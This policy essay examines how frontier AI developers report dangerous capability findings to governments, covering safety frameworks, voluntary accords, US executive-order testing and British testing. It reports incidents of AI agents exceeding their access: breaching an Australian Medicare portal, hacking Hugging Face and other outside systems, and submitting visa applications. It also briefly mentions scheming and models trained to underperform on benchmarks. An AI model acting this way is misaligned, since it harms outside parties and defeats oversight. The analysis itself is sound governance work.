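Twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them had set capability thresholds. OpenAI, for example, has a "High" threshold for models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" one for models that create an unprecedented kind of risk. It promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and to apply safeguards to a Critical model even during development. Meta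 promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the danger. A developer could keep all of these promises without telling anyone outside the company that its model had crossed a threshold.

Two developers may also classify the same result differently. A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and similar weapons, in the version METR quotes, if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and doesn't mention deployment. So a model that could guide a student through growing a known pathogen, but not spreading it, might cross only OpenAI's threshold. A government that heard from both companies only when a model crossed a threshold would have trouble comparing the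 two companies.

Only seven of the twelve frameworks commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. Without that effort, a test can rate a model below a threshold that it actually meets. xAI's framework is worded even more loosely, describing thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

### The promise to tell a government

Most of these frameworks can be traced to a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A few companies had begun to publish them the previous September, and at Seoul sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to do the same. Four more joined later. The UK government published the text as the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), in which the signatories also agreed to be open with the public about how they carried out their commitments, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to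 a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They were still to share the more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

The Seoul text loosely specified who should be notified, but not what would trigger a notification or when it would be due. Each company had to decide whether to make a more specific promise. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI developers on safety, looked for such promises in late 2025 and found them at two of the five companies.

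| Developer | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model needs stronger protections than the company's "ASL-2" standard | "A relevant U.S. Government entity" | None | "Will notify" |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to overall public safety | "Appropriate government authorities" | None | "Aim to share", where this will help safety |
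| OpenAI | No promise found | | | |
| Meta | No promise found | | | |
| xAI | No promise found | | | |

Anthropic's promise is the firmer of the two, but it depends on which safeguards a model needs, not on which dangerous capabilities the company finds. The company ranks its security and deployment protections by AI Safety Level (ASL). It first applied ASL-3, the level above ASL-2, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. Since then, a notice that a new model needs more than ASL-2 has provided little new information. If the hypothetical company had made the same promise and its model already needed the higher standard because of its knowledge of biology, it would owe the same notice with or without the nine exploits. That notice could mention only the safety level, and the agency would never learn about the exploits.

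Google DeepMind's promise is weak for a different reason, because it includes the word "unmitigated". If the hypothetical company trained its model to refuse requests for exploits and judged that this dealt with the danger, Google's wording would not require notice, even though the model would still have the ability. The company alone would judge whether the danger was material and whether the mitigation worked, so it could stay silent for a long time without clearly breaking its promise.

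Neither promise covers outside defenders. The maker of the file-transfer tool would have to hope that the government passed the warning on.

Both companies can also change the wording at any time. METR found provisions for updates in all twelve frameworks, so a developer could add a promise to notify governments or delete an existing one. California's SB 53 makes it harder to do this quietly, because a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. Outsiders would then at least see that a promise had been removed, and might reasonably wonder whether a finding had prompted the change.

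### Reporting early signs

Both promises apply only once a model is dangerous enough to need new protections or to threaten the public. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, proposes an earlier trigger in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025). It defines a precursory capability as a smaller skill that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. These skills form a scale from basic abilities up to "red lines", the levels of risk that a developer should not accept. Developers would report each precursory capability as soon as they identified it, before they deployed the model.

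Apollo illustrates the scale with scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals, but it is easy to apply to hacking too. A model might first learn to spot a known type of flaw in unfamiliar code, then to write a working exploit for it, and later to combine several exploits and move through a network without help. If the hypothetical company had followed Apollo's proposal, it would have sent a report when its model began to spot flaws reliably, giving officials some warning before anybody counted nine exploits.

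The reports would go to government AI safety institutes and similar bodies, such as the EU's AI Office. Those bodies would handle a report more strictly the closer its findings came to a red line, and could classify it if necessary. They would also alert one another when a model reached a listed skill, as long as the recipient could keep the alert secure.

Early reports should also be easier for a company to make. A report that a model has become better at reading code gives attackers and rivals much less information than a report of working exploits, and it does less damage to the company's reputation. A developer that has already reported the early steps might find it awkward not to report the next one, because officials would know what to ask about.

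Many precursors to dangerous abilities are ordinary, useful skills. For example, a model needs to program well to write either an exploit or accounting software. If developers reported every improvement in such skills, the institutes would receive many notices that resembled product announcements. Apollo proposes an agreed list of the skills that should be reported. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum should lead efforts to reach a preliminary consensus, and that formal standards organisations could eventually take over.

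A list would reduce the noise, but officials could miss a dangerous model if they treated the absence of a listed skill as proof of safety. Apollo describes precursory capabilities as skills without which a certain action would be impossible, which is a strong claim about software that developers do not fully understand. A model that is poor at planning a long attack might still succeed by making thousands of attempts.

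### Whether companies keep their promises

The most systematic study of voluntary AI promises covers commitments made before Seoul. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models with red teams, protecting unreleased model weights, and working towards sharing information with governments and each other about "dangerous or emergent capabilities".

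*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The five that had published something about their security therefore averaged only about 54%.

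These scores measure what companies have shown the public, which may differ from what they have done. A company with excellent security that never discussed it would score zero. The researchers also had no way to know whether a developer had privately briefed officials about a dangerous capability, as it had promised, or had kept a finding to itself. The study is good evidence that outsiders can't check many of the promises, but weaker evidence that the companies broke them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. They also criticise some commitments as underspecified, which makes it hard to tell what would count as a breach.

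The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. The signatories were supposed to publish theirs by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had not published one ten months after the deadline.

A few weeks before California's incident rules came into force, the Future of Life Institute checked a wider range of disclosures and found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers. It did find that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of how criminals and state-backed groups have misused their models. Google DeepMind had published one such study, and the Institute listed none from Meta or xAI about their frontier models. These accounts help defenders, but they cover past misuse, and a company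 can publish them without revealing what its next model can do.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has one of the more specific arrangements the Institute recorded. It said in a survey that it had set up a 24-hour communication protocol and contact points with government agencies for specific risk areas, such as biology and cyberattacks. This is the company's own account, and having a contact point does not oblige it to report a capability finding. Still, a developer needs to know whom to call if it wants to warn a government at short notice, and none of the American companies named an agency in its promises.

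"No information found" can also understate what a company does. The Institute found no promise by OpenAI to notify a government about a dangerous capability, yet OpenAI notified the US government in 2026 about the weaknesses it had discovered in cryptography.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent voluntary promise of 2026 came after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems. On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes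 the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
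3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

#### Where a finding would go

If the hypothetical company had signed, its internal controls should pick up the nine exploits, because cybersecurity is one of the listed subjects. The internal team would check that the controls had worked, and the board committee would receive a report. But none of the four layers requires the company to tell a government, another developer, the public or the makers of the nine vulnerable programs.

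The external auditor is the only outsider in the arrangement, but the company hires the auditor, who reports to the company's board. The auditor's task is to assess the controls, not to pass on what they reveal. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes the standard for the internal team, that controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A company could detect a very dangerous ability, record it carefully, tell nobody outside and still meet that standard.

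The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices for safety. They could exchange findings at those meetings, but they did not promise to.

The accord's six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, although METR reports that both have published safety frameworks. All six are based in the United States.

#### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable, after the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have in place minimum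 internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, made the commitments in xAI's place.

Outsiders can check some of this, such as whether a company has announced a roadmap by December 31. But the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work or for anyone to report a result to the task force. The government now has a body that meets with the companies and could receive capability findings, though it has not asked them to send any as part of this timetable.

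#### For and against self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump defended leaving the companies in charge partly on practical grounds, telling reporters that outsiders would find frontier models very hard to examine because they are so complex, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused them.

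This argument has some merit. The developer has the model, the computing power and the staff who know how to test it, and it can run a test months before any official hears that the model exists. Voluntary rules are also quicker to change. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had already made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

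Although the complexity of the models is a reason to let companies do the testing, it doesn't justify letting them withhold the results. An official doesn't need to understand how a model works to warn hospitals about a file-transfer tool. The accord could have required companies to test the models themselves and send officials a page of conclusions, without giving inspectors access to any model.

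Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objects on different grounds. He argues that developers are racing each other and that the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions, so only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself will reduce the danger. A promise to police themselves does little to change developers' incentives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some OpenAI staff had noticed the danger, and the board committee might help by giving such staff a route around the executives. It would help less if the directors felt the same commercial pressure.

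In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN calls for rules on who may audit and how, so that careless auditors can't undercut those who do the work properly. He would probably profit from such rules, but his worry is reasonable, because each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and a company in a hurry on 30 December has little reason to choose a demanding one.

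The people who signed or promoted the accord disagree about how much more the companies need to do. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as a claim that the job is done.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

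Developers made several disclosures in 2026 while these promises were in force or under discussion. In each case, the developer had found something that mattered to people outside the company and had considerable freedom to decide whom to tell.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April is the closest real parallel to the hypothetical company's situation. Like that company, Anthropic had two things to report: individual software flaws and a model's new ability to find them in large numbers. It planned to give the makers of the affected software the details of each flaw privately, with time to fix it, but it announced the capability to everyone at once.

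Anthropic also gave selected defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports much of the world's open-source software, along with about forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wrote in its *Project Glasswing* announcement (2026) that it was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

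Anthropic, a private company, decided who would get access. Software makers in the project could search their own code with the best available tool before attackers had anything similar, while those outside it knew the tool existed but could not use it. Anthropic had good reason to start with companies whose products run on billions of devices, but smaller firms and foreign governments had no obvious way to appeal its decision about which defenders would get a head start.

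The case also shows that the written promises had little to do with the outcome. Anthropic's promise to notify a US government body, in the wording the Future of Life Institute recorded, applies to a model's safety level. It would not have required Anthropic to warn Apple or the Linux Foundation, or to tell the public anything. Anthropic went well beyond its promise, and another developer with the same promise could have done much less without breaking it.

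#### The attack on HAWK

On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which computers use to confirm who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard, and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

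Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps an attacker needs to break it. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore reduces the work from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They must either have checked the attack very quickly or have seen it beforehand. Anthropic decided to publish the attack, which carried little risk because nobody had deployed HAWK. The experts choosing the new standard also needed to know about the flaw before anybody relied on it.

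Anyone who read the publication in July also learned that an AI system could break cryptography that had withstood years of human scrutiny. In Apollo's terms, that was an early sign of what Anthropic and OpenAI would disclose in December, and rivals and foreign intelligence agencies received it at the same time as everyone else.

#### The cryptographic weaknesses

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI later found were in cryptography that people already use, so the companies told the US government first and withheld the details. Most other defenders learned of the problem only in general terms, from the government's announcement on 2 December and the companies' joint statement on 5 December.

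After the companies told the government about their findings, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The restrictions partly meet the agency's reported request, but the companies kept control of their research, as far as is publicly known.

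The NSA is an awkward recipient for a finding of this kind because it helps protect American government systems and also breaks the codes of foreign ones. An agency with both jobs might want a weakness fixed quickly at home and left unfixed elsewhere. Nothing in the public record shows that the NSA had this in mind, and it could have made the same request simply to keep a dangerous method from spreading. But a developer that reports to only one government risks that government using the information for its own purposes.

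The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research because, she argues, nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, the months in which only a few people know about a weakness are useful mainly for warning and protecting everyone else. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too.

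The companies and the government made this decision jointly. The companies controlled the research and the text of their statement, and the government influenced what they disclosed and when. Neither side has described any role for banks, hospitals or other governments, which will have to replace their own cryptography.

#### An incident: the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

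The three months are counted from the breach, and OpenAI may not have known about it for all of that time. The delay would point to poor monitoring if OpenAI was slow to discover the breach, or poor judgment if it was slow to report it. Either way, the Australians would have been unable to check what the agent had seen. The case was not isolated. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

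American state law would not have helped Australia much. A breach that injured nobody would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, and even if it did, the report would go to a Californian agency. The previous year, the Future of Life Institute had found no public promise by OpenAI to report serious incidents to a government. Australia had its own computer logs, and its staff might have noticed the intrusion there without OpenAI's help.

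## Voluntary testing agreements with governments

A government can ask a developer for its model and run its own tests to find out what the model can do, rather than waiting for the developer to report it. The developer still decides whether to provide the model, but has little control over what the testers then notice.

The United States and Britain each have a public body that tests AI models under voluntary agreements. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a second American process, led largely by security agencies, for models that are unusually good at hacking.

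### The American agreements

The American testing centre has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus from safety research towards standards and national security, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

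The centre announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated both to reflect the new administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. It signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

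NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how developers give the centre models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what a model is able to do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can use secret information that they could not share with a company.

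If the hypothetical company with the nine exploits had such an agreement, it could give the centre a version of its model that never refuses requests. The testers might try the model on software that the company's security team had not thought of, perhaps including the government's own. They might find that the model can do something more dangerous than write exploits. Experts in several agencies could know about the ability within days, even if the company had written nothing about it.

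The makers of the nine vulnerable programs might still not hear about the flaws. NIST's announcement mentions feedback among agencies and "voluntary product improvements" by developers, but it doesn't describe how testers would share findings with outside defenders.

By May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not released. Testing before release is an advantage over the state laws, which mostly require developers to publish test results at release. It also shows that companies have been willing to let officials see models early. The count doesn't show which companies did so, how long the testers had, or whether a company ever withheld the model that officials would most have wanted to see.

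#### Legal form and powers

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are memoranda of understanding, according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such a memorandum sets out what each side intends to do and is usually not legally binding. The Next Web says that none of the five companies' agreements is a contract and that a company can withdraw at any time.

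The centre also has no power to subpoena documents, ask a court to stop a release, or delay one itself. The Next Web points out that if a company discovered a dangerous ability in its model, it could legally release the model without submitting it.

NIST's announcement gives the companies' names and the general purpose of the tests, but not when a developer must hand over a model, how long testing lasts or what officials must do if they find something alarming. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that submits its model two days before launch has complied with its agreement.

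Other parts of the government do have power over developers, and they used it in 2026. In June, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company on security before making them available again. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, recounts that episode and the government's close work with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Officials had asked OpenAI to limit that model at first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

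A company may therefore have the right to refuse a test but still have good reason to fear doing so. The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. That dispute was not about testing, but it showed developers that refusing a government request could hurt their business.

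This kind of pressure can make a company cooperate. Unlike a penalty for failing to report, it depends on officials deciding case by case whether to apply it, and they can only react to a model they know about.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process for testing models. They had to consult several officials, including the director of NIST, but the order doesn't name the testing centre. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

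#### The benchmark and the designation

The process starts with a set of classified tests that measure "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The hypothetical company's model found nine unknown flaws and wrote a working exploit for each, so it might well cross that threshold.

The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials. The Commerce Department is not on that list, although it runs the testing centre. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that the order makes an intelligence agency the lead evaluator of commercial AI. The firm adds that foreign developers may be reluctant to submit a model to an American spy agency, and that their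 own governments may object.

The NSA knows a great deal about breaking into computers, so it's a sensible choice for judging whether a model is good at it. But the agency both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, which makes it an awkward recipient here too. The Next Web reported in May that the NSA was already using Mythos.

A developer can ask the government to assess a model while it is still "under development". This is the earliest point at which officials could learn of a finding under the order, and the developer doesn't need to have a release date in mind. But the developer has to request the assessment, and section 3 doesn't direct it to do so after a worrying test.

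#### Thirty days of access

Once a model is covered, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That release would normally come before the public one, although news reports often describe the arrangement as a month's notice before public release. If the hypothetical company planned to give selected hospitals and software makers its model on 1 September and sell it to the public on 1 October, the government's period could begin on 2 August.

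The words "up to" set only a maximum, so a developer that gave three days of access would fit the wording as well as one that gave thirty. Three days might be enough to run a prepared benchmark but would be a poor substitute for weeks of testing the model with different tools.

Those thirty days also delay defenders. The government would have the company's model in August, while the maker of the file-transfer tool would wait until September. The delay is worthwhile if officials use the month to warn the people most at risk. But the order lets developers ask for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and it doesn't say whether those terms must let officials warn anyone.

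A month of access could expose a developer's technical secrets, and Ropes & Gray notes that the parties still had to negotiate the details of the protections. The order's final section says that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked would need to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

#### Choosing the trusted partners

The developer and the government then choose together which partners get early access. The stated aim is to encourage secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that need better tools, and provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate work on software flaws.

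Anthropic had chosen the defenders in Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. By July, the companies needed explicit government approval for their partner lists, according to a CNBC report described in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official told CNBC that companies take part in the process voluntarily and that the government doesn't approve AI releases.

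Government involvement could help a rural hospital that no AI company would have thought to invite, but it could equally help a well-connected firm get a powerful model before its competitors. Because the public can't see the selection criteria, a hospital that is left out can't find out why.

#### The clause against licensing

Section 3 rules out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the hypothetical company could ignore the process and launch its model without violating the order.

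The revoked Executive Order 14110 required companies to submit their own test results, while the newer arrangements let officials test models themselves.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Testing agreements with the centre | Executive Order 14409, section 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government gets | Results of the company's own tests | The model, often with weaker safeguards | The model |
| Subjects | A named list, including biological weapons and software exploits | National security risks in general | Cyber capabilities |
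| Timing | On an ongoing basis | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Can a company refuse? | No | Yes | Yes |

Independent tests are better evidence than a company's summary of its own tests. But the government gets that evidence only from companies that agree to provide it, whereas the older order legally required companies to disclose relevant results.

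### The framework completed in August

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August, officials went through it at the White House with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

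The public's information about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the White House meeting, the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but excludes open models, whose weights anybody can download. The same report says the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

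Excluding open models leaves a large gap in coverage. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't retrieve it, whereas it could change or withdraw a closed model that turned out to be dangerous. For an open model, a test before release is therefore the last chance to act on what the test finds. If the hypothetical company decided to give its model away, the framework would no longer apply, even though the risk to hospitals would be greater.

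The companies may not know exactly what they agreed to. They sent back changes to an early draft, but officials didn't let them scan or photograph the final text in August. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that industry participants were essentially relying on memory. A company could break its promise because it misremembered a deadline, or break it deliberately and claim to have misremembered.

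#### Why the text is secret

The White House has not explained why it kept the framework private, and it did not respond when Semafor asked. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that officials nonetheless planned a public event to promote it. Forlini mentions two possible motives for the secrecy, national security and a wish to avoid outside input, but does not settle on either.

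There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train a model to do badly on published questions, and the questions might teach people how to attack real systems. These reasons don't apply to the rules around the benchmark. The executive order classifies only the testing process, and officials could publish the notice period, the definition of an open model and the appeals process without revealing any questions.

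A Semafor columnist suggests a more innocent explanation, that there is little to hide yet because officials are still working out how to evaluate these models. This fits the vague definition of "state-of-the-art". But unfinished rules would benefit from outside criticism, and secrecy makes that much harder.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the decision, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, another critic, has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act to have a civilian agency oversee frontier AI in public view (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

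McGuire worries that companies can ignore the rules and Thierer worries that they can't, and both could be right. A large company that has seen the government take a rival's models off the market will probably take part in voluntary testing. Industry sources described to Semafor their fear that a small company may not know about the testing because officials never briefed it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that when AI systems have such large effects, the public shouldn't have to accept them on "institutional faith" without evidence it can verify. The secret framework requires the public to trust both the companies that submit models and the officials who test them.

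### Findings that the process misses

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the ability to guide a student through making a dangerous pathogen would not make a model a covered frontier model. The centre's testers might still discover that ability under their own agreements, which cover national security risks more generally. The two processes therefore partly make up for each other's gaps, but only for a company that has signed up to both.

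Ropes & Gray warns that because the threshold is secret, a developer may not know whether its model meets it. A cautious company would ask, but a less cautious one could truthfully say it did not know its model was covered, and nobody outside the government could prove otherwise.

The framework also has no procedure for companies to report publicly when a model harms somebody before its release. That gap became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had hacked into outside systems three times.

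Later, on 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The task force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The demand covers only incidents, so the hypothetical company would still not have to report its exploits, which have harmed nobody.

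#### Models that stay inside the company

The thirty-day access period in section 3 is counted back from a planned release. If the hypothetical company decides to use its model only for its own research, there is no planned release and the period never starts.

A company that holds back a model because it's dangerous would have no occasion under section 3 to show it to the government. Even if that decision is sound, officials could end up knowing less about the company's most dangerous model than about the weaker ones it sells.

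The company has two options left. It could ask the NSA to assess the model during development, since that provision doesn't depend on a release, or it could submit the model to the testing centre, which had evaluated unreleased models before May 2026. Those evaluations are encouraging, but some of the models may have been awaiting launch, so the evaluations don't show that a developer would submit a model it never meant to release.

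If the company takes neither route, California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use may be the only reports due in the United States until New York's and Illinois's rules take effect. The hacking of Hugging Face showed that a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. A better trigger would be a model's first substantial use inside the company, or a test result above the threshold, because both can happen long before anyone chooses a release date.

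### British testing and the American request

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse. The government set it up after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. Like the American centre, it depends on developers for early access, but its annual budget is roughly eight times as large.

The institute's position weakened in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for British testing, the first time it had done so with a new model (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the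 models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

That reasoning makes sense from the American side, because officials will want to fix any government computers a model can break into before more people can use the model. But making the British wait delays their defenders. British hospitals may run the same file-transfer tool as American ones, and British testers might notice a danger that the Americans had missed.

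On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had already reversed the policy and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) also reported the reversal and described it as a sign of a softer attitude towards international safety work. Neither the request nor the reversal came with a public document, and the companies did not immediately comment on either.

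Whatever the exact details, Britain's access to American models depends on the goodwill of the companies and on the American government not objecting. If that government changed its position, British officials could be left waiting for a finding about a model that people in Britain would soon be using.

### The American centre's independence

Testing helps outsiders only if the testers can report what they find. By autumn 2026, the American centre had stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published on 8 November, found that it also had no permanent head and a budget of only $10 million a year.

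Its leadership had been unstable since April, when the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The White House reportedly removed him because of his connection to Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary,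 according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The offices that Kratsios and Cairncross run had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June. The model testers would then be working for the people who negotiate with the companies. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

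The Associated Press did not report that anyone had changed a finding, and the closer relationship could speed up an urgent warning. An official who learned of the nine exploits could reach the National Cyber Director in minutes. But without published reports, outsiders have lost their best way to notice if officials suppressed something.

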